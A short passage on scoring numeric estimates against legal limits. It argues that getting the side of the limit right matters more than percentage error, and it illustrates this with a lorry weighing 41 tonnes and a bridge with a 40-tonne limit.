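Legal limits need more care. If the question asks for the limit itself, an answer slightly too high could lead someone to break the law, while one slightly too low might only cause inconvenience. None of the metrics above reflects that difference. If the model has to estimate a quantity that someone will compare with a limit $L$, the relevant score is whether the estimate falls on the same side as the truth:

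$$\mathbf{1}\big[(\hat{y}>L)=(y>L)\big].$$

An estimate with a lower sMAPE can lead to a worse decision. If a lorry weighs 41 tonnes, an estimate of 39 tonnes has an sMAPE of 2.5% and an estimate of 80 tonnes has one of 32%. But if the lorry has to cross a bridge with a 40-tonne limit, only someone relying on the second estimate would keep it off.
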